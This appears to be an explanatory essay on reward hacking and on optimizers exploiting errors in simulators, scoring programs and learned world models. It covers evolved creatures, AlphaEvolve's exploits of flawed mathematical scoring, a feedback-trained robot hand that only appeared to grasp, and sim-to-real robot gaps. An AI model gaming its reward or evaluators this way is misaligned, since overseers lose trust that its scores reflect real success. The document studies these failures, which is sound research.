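*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without achieving what its designer wanted. The definition starts from a base policy that represents typical behaviour. A proxy reward must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces, but the two can differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy's.

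Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator where the proxy is average speed and the true objective is total commuting time. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy might raise the average speed by making a few cars wait on an entry ramp so that everyone else can drive faster. A stationary car isn't extreme, but one that never leaves the ramp is rare in normal traffic. In this simulator and three other realistic settings, they found that the correlation broke down under optimization and the true reward fell below that of the base policy.

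Their threshold is useful for simulators too. The search has done harm only if the new design is worse than the one the company already had. A new design that falls short of its simulated score may still be an improvement.

### Exploits and plain bugs

Defining "extremal" by rarity makes the category broader but less informative. Almost every undiscovered error lies in conditions that nobody tested, because someone would probably have found it otherwise. If "extremal" covers all these errors, an engineer learns little from the label about where the next failure will be.

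*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the term more loosely, calling a failure extremal whenever optimization past some threshold makes the true outcome worse. Its example is a program that maximizes test coverage by writing tests that run the code without checking its logic. This failure doesn't require extreme inputs.

The category is most useful when the error grows steadily with distance from the validated conditions, as with the Euler method and the lift formula. An engineer who knows the approximation can then predict which way it will fail and can often estimate how far the search can safely go, so limits on speed or angle will help.

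The collision fault is better described as a bug, because the code doesn't do what its programmer intended. The fault depends on a particular contact between two corners, so limiting the robot's speed may not prevent it. It could even occur inside the validated region, between two poses that someone tested. Better verification might find it, and a programmer could then fix it permanently. A shorter time step, by contrast, only raises the speed at which the Euler method becomes unreliable.

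*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* groups the Euler error and the collision fault together as "unintended debugging". This makes sense for researchers who want to repair their simulators, since the search revealed both problems. But the grouping obscures the fact that they could have predicted one of them from the equations.

Selection also matters for bugs. If a fault affects one candidate in a million, a search through a million candidates has about a 63% chance of including at least one that triggers it. The general form of Goodhart's law covers such cases even when they don't fit the extremal category well.

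### Goals that nobody can measure directly

Simulators seem to be an easier case than Goodhart problems with human goals, because an engineer who doubts a simulated lift value can have the wing built and measure its lift. There is no comparable way to measure how well a society satisfies human values.

Arbital explains the difference by distinguishing between what people value, the formal target they give an AI system, and the system's current estimate of that target. More evidence brings the estimate closer to the target, but it can't correct a target that people defined wrongly. An engineer with a simulator is mostly trying to improve an estimate, and measurements are the right kind of evidence for that.

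In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim regards extremal failures as avoidable mistakes of over-optimization. He advises checking externally before moving too far, especially outside the range of existing data. An engineer who can build prototypes can follow this advice literally by testing them.

The advantage is real but limited, because a company may be able to build only ten of the million candidates it simulated. If all ten fail, the engineers know the simulator was wrong about them, but they don't know which of the others are good.

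Some kinds of performance are also very hard to measure, even after the object is built. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Testing for forty years of wear in less than forty years relies on another model, this one of how materials age.

Human goals can also be partly measured, since people can judge results, but those judgments are themselves proxies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites a case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball. Its own experiments leave out this gap between what people approve of and what they want.

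The same gap exists in engineering whenever someone chooses a quantity to maximize. In an early experiment, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving across the ground, and he scored them by average speed. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over. A real body of that shape would also pick up speed as it fell, so building one would have confirmed the simulator's prediction without producing a creature that could walk.

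## Documented cases in hand-written simulators

Karl Sims's falling creatures came from a badly chosen score. The simulated physics of the fall was sound, but in other experiments with the same kind of creature, evolution found errors in the physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes these cases alongside similar ones from other laboratories. Sims built each creature from connected blocks, with a small neural network that varied the torque at its joints. Evolution changed the bodies and networks together, so it could alter how fast a limb moved, how heavy it was and what it bumped into.

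### The swimmers and the Euler method

The twitching swimmers exploited errors in the Euler method, which had worked well for typical movements. Selection for fast swimming made their limbs move faster until the errors accumulated and drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

The formula given earlier for the false energy follows from a short calculation. Take a limb that swings like a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second). With a time step h, the Euler method computes

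new x = x + hv
new v = v − hω²x

The limb's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². If one substitutes the new values, the terms that contain both x and v cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + (ωh)²) × old energy

The multiplier depends only on ωh, which measures how much of a swing the limb completes in one step.

| ωh | Steps per swing | Energy after 100 steps | Energy after one swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
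| 0.01 | 628 | 1.01 times the original | 1.06 times |
| 0.1 | 63 | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 13 | about 5 billion times | 17 times |

Comparing equal numbers of steps exaggerates the contrast, because 100 steps cover eight swings of the fastest limb but only about a sixth of a swing of the slowest. Even over a single swing, though, the slowest limb's energy grows by 6%, while the fastest limb's grows to 17 times its starting value.

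Friction can hide this error at ordinary speeds. Suppose the time step is 0.01 seconds and friction proportional to speed removes about 1% of the limb's energy per step. The multiplier then becomes 1 − 0.01 + (ωh)². For a limb that swings once per second, (ωh)² is about 0.004, so the simulated energy falls by 0.6% per step instead of 1%. The limb slows down, as a real one would, so an engineer watching it would probably see nothing wrong. At five swings per second, the multiplier is 1.089, and after one second the limb has nearly 5,000 times its original energy. The limb gains energy instead of losing it above about 1.6 swings per second.

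It also makes sense that the twitching parts were small. Halving every dimension of a block reduces its moment of inertia, or resistance to turning, to one thirty-second, so the same torque accelerates it 32 times as fast.

These figures illustrate Sims's problem but don't reconstruct his program. His creatures' limbs moved under torques from a neural network, and his time step and the drag in his simulated water would change all the numbers. He patched the simulator after seeing the results, and the creatures then evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

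### Faults in collisions, time steps and stored numbers

Sims also selected creatures for jumping. His simulator could apparently handle ordinary jumps, but a fault in its collision code threw a creature into the air if it brought the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. The search pushed the creatures toward postures that triggered this fault, which gave them a burst of upward motion that their joints had not produced. The fault was easy to see because the creatures leapt like impossibly strong grasshoppers.

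Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells. It used short steps for creatures with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and long steps for creatures with few. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the time step so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the program detecting a collision. The program then corrected the overlap with an upward force, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. This motion looked nothing like the locomotion the researchers wanted.

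Many simulators calculate this kind of force as if the ground were a stiff spring. A spring of stiffness k gives a cell at depth d an energy of ½kd² as it pushes the cell out. A real object would have lost that much energy on the way in, but a cell that sinks within a single time step meets no resistance. With a downward speed v and a time step h, the cell sinks by vh in one step, so it can gain up to ½k(vh)² of net energy. Doubling the time step quadruples this maximum. Cheney's simulator may have used a different formula, but most would reward a longer step in some way.

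The number of cells was part of the design, so the search could in effect control the simulator's accuracy. Validating this simulator with large creatures would have measured its error only at short time steps. Cheney's team added damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature and adjusted the formula for the time step.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good solution had to stop the aircraft quickly with little stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

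Feldt found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The simulator could calculate moderate forces, but it had limited memory for each number, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero. For example, a program that stores whole numbers in 16 bits can count up to 65,535, so it would record a force of 65,536 units as zero. The evolved software got a perfect score for gentleness because it braked with so much force that the simulator recorded none.

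In this case, a stronger force makes the score worse until the calculation overflows, and then the score becomes perfect. A gradient-based search that began with gentle braking would have moved away from the overflow. Evolutionary search also tries scattered candidates, including very poor ones, and only one of them had to exceed the limit. Engineers therefore can't rule out an exploit by checking that the score gets worse toward the edge of the validated region.

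Long use under ordinary conditions doesn't reliably expose such faults either. Researchers at the University of Freiburg applied evolutionary search to the arcade game *Q\*bert* and found a sequence of moves after which the game kept awarding points without advancing to the next level. The best score by a computer program rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug. The game doesn't simulate anything real, so it has no model error, but over decades of normal play, players had tested its code far more thoroughly than most engineers can test a simulator.

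Some absurd results come from incomplete specifications rather than simulator errors. An evolutionary search for lens systems produced a design that outperformed earlier ones by a factor of two and met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The optical calculation may well have been right. The specifications didn't require lenses to be small enough to build, so a more accurate simulator wouldn't have helped.

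### Mathematical searches with approximate scores

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) reports similar exploits in pure mathematics. Terence Tao, who had warned about the instability of argmax, is a co-author. The team tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites computer programs, a scoring program evaluates the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round.

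Here the scoring program acts as the simulator, and the exact value of the quantity corresponds to true performance. The comparison is useful because mathematicians have often proved a limit on the exact value, so a score beyond that limit must come from an error. An engineer with a surprisingly good wing design, by contrast, can't be sure it performs as predicted without building it.

The researchers observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a scoring program that checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must be positive for all x from 0 to 1, and the program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

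f(x) = 1 − 5 sin²(10πx)

equals 1 at all eleven of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them, it equals −4. Someone who picked functions by hand would rarely choose one that oscillates exactly in time with the checks, but a search that gets a better score from such a function has a reason to find it.

One example is a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a large graph can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer for every share. AlphaEvolve had to rediscover it by proposing 100 graphs, each plotted as one point on a chart of triangles against links. The researchers joined these points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, where a smaller area was better.

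The true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two correct points can run below it. A graph with 50% of all possible links can avoid triangles, but one with 66.7% must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. At a link share of 60%, a straight line between these two points gives 13.3%, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 14.2%, so no graph can reach the line. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than the proven optimum.

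The researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds everywhere. Adding links never lowers the minimum number of triangles, and it raises the minimum share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of links. They drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, so the true curve must lie on or below all of these lines. In the example, the bound at 60% is 22.2%, well above the true 14.2%. The new score used values that were too high between the points, and the search could improve it only by proposing a graph that filled the gap. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

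This repair worked because the researchers knew how steeply the curve could rise. Engineers seldom know a comparable limit for a physical system. For example, a wing's lift coefficient changes by about 0.11 per degree of angle of attack before a stall, but that rate doesn't limit how suddenly lift can drop afterwards.

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted with AlphaEvolve went worse. It asks for a function that makes a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible, and mathematicians had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically and accepted any function AlphaEvolve suggested. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. They say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. They didn't rerun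 the problem, but this restriction had worked well on several related ones.

In other problems, the researchers added safeguards in advance. One was whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders may come closest extremely far away, where rounding errors are large, so the researchers required all contacts to lie within a cube 100 units wide. In another problem, they could choose between a fast scoring program with ordinary rounding, which they call leaky, and a slower one that used exact fractions.

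They also looked for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they wrote a check that counted only the parts certain to stay inside the corridor. It showed that their best solid had a volume of at least 1.81, while their ordinary estimate was 1.84. An optimizer that maximizes the guaranteed volume can't benefit from overestimates, but it may pass over a solid that is actually larger.

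### Winners tried on real machines

People noticed all these exploits because the results were absurd or broke a known limit. An exploit that made a simulated robot only 5% faster would look like an ordinary success until someone tried it on a real robot. Robotics engineers have run many such tests because they can load a new policy onto a robot they already own.

*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) compares lap times for one policy on one indoor circuit. The robot took 6.1 seconds per lap in simulation and 6.85 seconds in reality, an 11% lower average speed. The researchers trained this policy on 46 kilometres of randomized synthetic trails and gave up some top speed to make it more robust.

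The researchers also trained a specialized policy on a simulated copy of a single trail, with the minimum speed during exploration raised to 10 metres per second. Its peak speed in simulation exceeded 8 metres per second, which earlier work had found to be the real robot's limit on flat indoor ground. The researchers didn't try this policy on the real trail, and describe the gap between simulation and reality at higher speeds as unsolved.

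The 11% figure therefore comes from the more cautious policy. The gap is probably larger for the policy optimized hardest for speed, but nobody has measured it. Robotics teams have good reasons not to test a policy likely to wreck the robot, so published gaps may tend to exclude the most strongly optimized policies. The researchers also avoid comparing the specialized policy's simulated time with the general policy's real time, since part of the difference would come from the policies rather than the simulator.

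Another measure of agility is how quickly a robot's joints move back and forth. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) examines legs whose motors drive the joints through connecting rods. Its frequency tests showed that a mismatch in inertia between the simulator and the hardware became more pronounced at higher frequencies. This is expected from basic mechanics, because the torque needed to swing a limb through a fixed angle is proportional to its inertia multiplied by the square of the frequency. A 10% error in the simulator's inertia therefore causes a torque error 25 times as large at five swings per second as at one.

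The researchers then had the robot walk in circles, with rapid joint accelerations and repeated contact with the ground, and compared its speed with the simulated speed. They ran five laps for each method, which is enough to estimate the typical gap between the two speeds, but a failure that happens once in a hundred laps would probably not appear.

A policy can also fail in conditions that don't seem extreme. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the researchers adjusted a simulator until the simulated robot's movements resembled recordings from the real one. When they tried this with Digit, a humanoid robot, the original policy failed completely at walking backward. The recordings contained no valid examples of backward walking, and the method couldn't find settings that reproduced the fall in simulation.

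This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to fix a simulator with data from its failures. A policy that works moderately well produces long recordings of the conditions that matter, but one that falls over immediately produces almost no data, even though that is when the simulator needs the most correction. The researchers acknowledge that their approach assumes the first policy transfers well enough to produce useful data.

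Testing on hardware also covers only some conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a real reconfigurable chip, without a simulator, so every score was a true measurement. After 5,000 generations, the circuit could perfectly distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. But it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. When he disconnected parts that seemed to play no role, the circuit performed worse, because it used a subtle electromagnetic coupling between them.

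### Policies that transferred directly

Policies trained only in simulation often do work on real robots. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) report successful transfers to three main legged robots and ten others, without further training on the hardware. They didn't randomize the robot's simulated dynamics during training, which many teams do so that the policy can't rely on one set of values, but they did vary the terrain, the ground friction and the pushes on the robot.

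Instead, they measured each robot carefully. They held its body in the air so that the legs could swing freely, then moved all the joints back and forth for 20 to 60 seconds at steadily changing frequencies. They replayed the same commands in 4,096 parallel simulations with different parameter values and used evolutionary search to find the values that best reproduced the recorded movements. Each joint had four parameters (inertia, two kinds of friction and a position offset), and the whole robot shared one delay parameter, so a robot with twelve joints had 49 parameters.

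A simulator can match the recordings closely even with wrong parameters. If a joint's inertia, damping and controller strength all double, the joint moves exactly as before. The team therefore set the controller strength to its known value and fitted only the other parameters.

They also considered which movements a policy could produce. Ideally, they say, the recorded frequencies should extend to half the rate at which the policy issues commands, since the policy can't produce higher frequencies. If a robot's structure can't withstand those frequencies, the recordings should cover at least twice the highest frequency expected in its gait. Engineers usually work in the opposite order, validating a simulator under ordinary conditions and then letting a search move to any conditions that improve the score.

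The reward probably helped too. The policy earned reward for matching a commanded speed and lost it for energy use, collisions and hard footfalls. These three penalties discouraged violent movement, which a reward for top speed alone would not have done. The simulator's errors in modeling motors and contacts tend to be largest during such movement.

On the four-legged robot ANYmal, the policies from Bjelonic and colleagues improved on existing gaits, reducing the cost of transport (the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance) by 32% compared with earlier state-of-the-art methods. So an optimizer can find real improvements in a hand-written simulator if the simulator is accurate for the movements those improvements require.

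A policy can transfer well from simulation to a real robot even at high speed. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that reached 4.01 metres per second on an 8-metre indoor runway, which differed from the commanded speed by 0.20 metres per second, or about 5%. On stairs, it averaged 1.31 metres per second with an error of 0.15, or about 11%. The relative error was larger on stairs despite the lower speed, presumably because stairs are harder than a flat floor. Both errors are measured against the commanded speed, not the speed in simulation, so they show that the policy worked at high speed but don't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

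Muratore and colleagues, by contrast, saw failures when they relied on the manufacturer's parameter values, even though balancing a ball or a pole sounds easier than running. Measuring the particular robot carefully may therefore matter more than how hard the task looks, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to be sure.

### Why the anecdotes can't give a rate

These cases cannot show how often a search ends in an exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes drawn from 90 submissions, which were requested on mailing lists for researchers in the field, and calls them a "greatest hits" collection. The request was for surprises, so an experiment that went as planned had no reason to appear.

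It is unknown how many experiments the researchers on the mailing lists had run between them. The 90 surprises they submitted would be 9% of 1,000 experiments, but less than 0.1% of 100,000. Many of the surprises had nothing to do with simulator errors. Some were valid solutions that nobody had expected. For example, when researchers asked for a gait in which no foot touched the ground, a simulated six-legged robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. According to the paper, the most common surprise is probably a score that fails to express what the researcher wanted.

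Other biases work in the opposite direction, causing exploits to be underreported. Researchers often treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish only the final experiment. They may never notice an exploit with a believable score, particularly if nobody builds the winning design. The published cases therefore overrepresent spectacular failures and probably omit most of the less striking ones.

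The successful transfers are also a selected sample. Papers that introduce a training method usually report robots on which it worked, and a team whose robot failed may have nothing to publish. The thirteen robots show that direct transfer is possible on quite different machines, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is to work on another robot.

Researchers can't tell from the size of the gap between simulated and real performance how much of it comes from selection. If the bicycle robot's real tyres have less grip than the simulated ones, every policy may be about 11% slower in reality, including one that nobody optimized for speed. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would have to run ordinary policies on the same track and compare their gaps with the winner's. If the ordinary policies were 3% slower in reality and the winner was 11% slower, the 8-point difference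 would suggest that the search had favoured policies that benefit from the simulator's errors.

The mathematical experiments have the most complete record, because Georgiev and colleagues list every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. But their two detailed accounts of exploits among 67 problems don't establish a rate of 3%, because some scores were exact and left nothing to exploit, the researchers had protected others in advance, and they didn't set out to count exploits.

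## Learned simulators and the policies trained in them

In all of these cases, people wrote the simulator or the scoring program by hand. Engineers also use learned simulators, called world models, for tasks such as folding a towel, where the physics is hard to write down.

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) divides a world model into three parts, all estimated from logged interactions. The parts predict what follows an action, how much reward the outcome earns, and which tasks are likely to come up. Yang wants agents to do most of their training in such models because real trials are slow and expensive.

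### How engineers train a world model

Recent world models for robots generate video. The model in *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes five camera frames and the robot's next eight actions, and generates the eight frames that should follow. Engineers train it by feeding it recorded actions and adjusting its parameters until its frames resemble those the camera captured. A separate network, the reward model, estimates from the generated frames how far the robot has progressed in its task.

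A policy can then train without a robot. The policy receives a generated frame and chooses actions, and the world model generates the next frames from those actions. Engineers call each simulated attempt a rollout.

Engineers usually validate a world model by comparing its predictions with recordings held back from training. These recordings show the same kind of behaviour as the training data, so the model is validated only for roughly that behaviour. A hand-written simulator at least applies the same law of gravity to movements that nobody tested, whereas a world model has only the regularities it learned from its recordings, which may not hold for new movements.

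*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compares a world model trained on six hours of human demonstrations with one trained on six hours of a robot playing unsupervised with the same objects. It scores both with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so lower is better. On successful attempts the two models were almost equal, at 0.084 and 0.082. On missed grasps, which demonstrations seldom contain, the model trained on demonstrations scored 0.080 and the one trained on robot play scored 0.066. The most common error in models trained on human data was showing a failed attempt as a success.

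### How training finds the errors

The best-known early example is from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of a game based on *Doom*, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then evolved a small policy inside the network's version of the game. In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts, but this didn't work in the real game. The researchers explained that such policies usually reach situations unlike the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong.

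The same thing can happen to a robot that learns to pick up a cup. Suppose a careful grasp works 60% of the time and a hasty one works 20% of the time. The world model was trained on recordings of a policy that grasped hastily in only 5% of its attempts, so it saw few hasty grasps and many examples of a cup rising after the gripper closed. It correctly predicts that a careful grasp will work 60% of the time, but it predicts that a hasty one will work 80% of the time.

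| Stage | Share of hasty grasps | Simulated success | Real success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded policy | 5% | 61% | 58% |
| Midway through training | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| End of training | 90% | 78% | 24% |

At the start of training, the simulator is off by 3 points on average, which would pass most validation tests. But hasty grasps earn more simulated reward, so they become more common as training continues. By the end, they are 18 times as common as in the recordings, and the average error is 18 times as large.

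The example keeps the error for each kind of grasp fixed. In practice, a changing policy also makes movements that don't appear in the recordings, so the predictions themselves can get worse as training goes on.

World models often mistake failures for successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper open too early, then executed them in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, to see which failed. On one group of tasks, a publicly released model gave a value above 0.5, on a scale where higher values predict success, to 79% of the failures but only about 70% of the successful attempts. Overall, its values separated the two no better than chance, so picking the altered attempt with the highest value would have meant selecting for model error.

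### How errors compound

A world model that predicts eight frames at a time has to use its own output as input to produce a long rollout. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides each prediction into three stages: an encoder compresses the image, a network predicts the next compressed state, and a decoder turns that state back into an image. Each stage can fail on unfamiliar input, and later stages amplify errors from earlier ones.

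For a simple model of this process, let d be the error in the gripper's simulated position. Each prediction multiplies the existing error by a factor L and adds a new error ε:

new d = L × d + ε

Starting from no error, after t predictions this gives

d = ε × (Lᵗ − 1) / (L − 1)

or simply ε × t if L is 1. With an ε of 0.1 millimetres and an L of 1, the error is 1.6 millimetres after 16 predictions and 6.4 after 64. If L is 1.05, the error is 2.4 millimetres after 16 predictions but 43 after 64, more than enough to miss a cup. When L is below 1, for instance because the policy keeps correcting its course, the error levels off.

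In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define hallucination as a systematic mismatch between simulated and real outcomes while a policy and a world model interact. They attribute its growth to feedback between the two and to the policy's actions drifting away from the recorded ones. Their own world model had an LPIPS (lower is better) of 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512. The model always receives the first frame of the rollout as a fixed reference. In a separate test on fewer tasks, removing that frame raised the 512-frame LPIPS from 0.091 to 0.133.

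LPIPS compares whole images, so it can miss small differences that matter to the task, such as whether a cup is in the gripper's grasp or just out of reach. The error may therefore be less manageable than it seems from the fact that it only doubles when the rollout becomes four times as long. The researchers also took these measurements on held-back recordings, so they capture the effect of feeding the model's predictions back into it, but not the drift that comes from training a policy.

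### Restarts and refitting

WoVR is a method for training vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It tries to limit both sources of hallucination.

To limit the feedback, Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the world model doesn't have to predict the whole approach to a cup before the grasp. To limit the effect of drift, they refit the world model once during training. They first train it on 1,500 attempts by the original policy and improve the policy inside it. Then they update the world model with 1,000 recorded attempts by the improved policy and continue improving the policy.

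The researchers tested WoVR on four groups of ten LIBERO tasks, starting from a policy trained on one demonstration of each task. This policy succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies in a world model, raised the average to 50.9%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. Each method could use 2,500 attempts in LIBERO itself per group of tasks. Training the policy directly on that many attempts, without a world model, raised the average to only 44.6%. An imperfect world model can therefore be worth using, at least when real attempts are scarce.

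To find out how much the refitting contributed, they varied the world model's training data on two of the four groups.

| Attempts used to train the world model | Average success of the final policy |
| --- | --- |
| None (original policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

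Another 1,000 attempts by the original policy added 1.7 points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added 6.7, so refitting added 5 points with the amount of data held equal. Without the restarts, the full method reached 79.7%, 2.8 points lower than with them. Before the refit, success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, as in the example with the cup. The two agreed better after the refit.

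The cup example also suggests why it matters which policy collects the data. If the original policy uses the hasty grasp in 5% of its attempts, 1,000 more attempts add 50 examples of that grasp. If the improved policy uses it in 90% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts add 900 examples, most of them failures, and the world model has a good chance of learning that the grasp doesn't work.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment can't confirm it. The improved policy also succeeds more often, so its recordings probably show more completed tasks and more of the later stages, which could improve the world model's predictions for any policy. Refitting also splits the policy's training into two rounds. A cleaner test would refit the model on 1,000 attempts by another equally skilled policy that moves differently. The table also gives single figures without margins of error, so repeating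 the experiment might change the 5 points somewhat.

WoVR had most of its lead over WMPO even without refitting. On the same two groups, WMPO averaged 66.6%, WoVR without the refit scored about 11 points higher, and the refit added another 5. WoVR also uses a larger video model than WMPO and feeds actions into it differently. The comparison doesn't show how much each change helped.

Xu and colleagues have evidence that other properties of the training data matter besides whether it matches the policy. They fine-tuned one world model on failures from fresh attempts by a policy, and another on the same number of failures from their altered demonstrations. The gap between the average values a model gave to successful and failed attempts was 0.014 with the policy's own failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so the model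 can only predict the different outcome by taking the changed actions into account. In this comparison, the researchers measured prediction, not the success of policies trained in the two models.

On the group of tasks where the released model had rated 79% of failures as likely successes, fine-tuning on official data alone left the share at about 80%. Adding the altered demonstrations cut it to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run with the lowest share, however, the model wrongly rated 38% of successful attempts as failures, up from 31%. Both error rates matter, because a world model that rated every attempt a failure would never overrate one but would be useless for training.

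### Discounting doubtful rewards

Chen, Liu and colleagues keep the world model fixed and reduce the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. They train a detector to give each group of eight generated frames a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The training targets come from comparing generated frames with recorded ones on the objects' appearance, depth and motion, together with a measure of image quality. During policy training, the detector works without the recorded frames, and the reward R becomes

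adjusted R = (1 − α × H) × R

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

The detector worked well on a small test of 50 short LIBERO clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Given a random pair of one hallucinated clip and one that wasn't, it scored the hallucinated clip higher about 94% of the time. Poor image quality alone picked out the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips in this sample tended to look better than the others.

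The effect of the penalty depends on how the training uses the rewards. HaWMPO, like WoVR, uses a form of reinforcement learning that runs several rollouts of the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one rollout out of eight appears to succeed only because of a hallucination, and the other seven get no reward. With an α of 0.3, the false success's reward falls from 1 to perhaps 0.73, but the group's average and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the training reinforces it as strongly as before.

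The penalty starts to work when a group also contains a sound success. If the sound success has an H of 0.1 and the false one has an H of 0.9, then with an α of 0.3, training pushes about a third less strongly toward the false success than toward the sound one. With an α of 1, training slightly discourages the false success.

The results were mixed. Across three groups of LIBERO tasks, the original policy averaged 48.7% success, training without the hallucination score reached 60.9%, and training with it reached 63.7%. With α at 0.3, the score raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on the Spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on Object, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on Goal. Raising α to 1 brought Goal up to 66.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to worse hallucination on the Goal tasks, which is plausible. But choosing the penalty with the best test result is also a form of selection,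 so the 66.2% is probably slightly too high.

Their version of training without the score reproduces WoVR without the refit and stops after 200 training steps. It reached 49.6% on Object, while Jiang and colleagues reported 76.2% there for WoVR without the refit. The original policy started at about 36% in both papers. This 27-point difference between nearly identical methods is much larger than the benefit either paper measured for refitting or for the hallucination score, so comparisons within one paper are more informative than comparisons between papers.

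### When exploits do little harm

Yin, Mei and colleagues fine-tuned policies for a real robot arm inside several world models, including ones trained on human data for comparison. In several of the comparison runs, the policy partly collapsed into exploiting the world model's false predictions, making movements that earned high reward in the model but were poor or senseless in reality. Many of these policies still worked well on the real robot.

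Yin and colleagues suspect that the exploits depended on situations that never arise in reality. For example, a policy might learn a strange movement for when a simulated cup splits in two. Real cups don't do this, so the robot never makes the movement, but it keeps any useful skills it learned in the same training. The hasty grasp is more dangerous because it begins with a cup on a table, which the real robot encounters on every attempt.

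They also found that prolonged fine-tuning could raise simulated success while real success fell, and that a policy got worse on the real robot after training in the world model built from demonstrations. The paper doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. It recommends stopping early based on real trials, or keeping the policy close to the original.

The researchers also report that random variation in the world model's predictions made policies more robust, perhaps because each policy had to cope with several plausible futures. They give no comparison with the randomness switched off, so this is only their impression.

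Ha and Schmidhuber varied the randomness in their simulated game through a setting called temperature. At a very low temperature, the simulated monsters never shot, whatever the player did. Policies trained there usually got a perfect simulated score of 2,100, but in the real game they did worse than a policy that moved at random, which averaged 210. Nearly every policy got the same perfect score without needing a clever exploit, so the search had nothing useful to select for. Higher temperatures made exploits harder to find, but if the temperature was too high, the simulated game became too difficult to learn.

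Randomness can help only if the model sometimes generates the outcome that would really occur. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRESSDREAM* that ordinary sampling can easily miss a rare failure, so they steer the world model toward such failures instead.

### Results on real robots

Jiang and colleagues label their LIBERO results as coming from the "real environment", but LIBERO is a simulator. Their world model learned from LIBERO's images, so a policy that succeeds in LIBERO works despite the differences between the world model and LIBERO, but it may still fail on a real table. The LIBERO percentages are therefore weak evidence of real performance, though both teams also tested their policies on physical robots.

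| Robot | Original policy | Earlier method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
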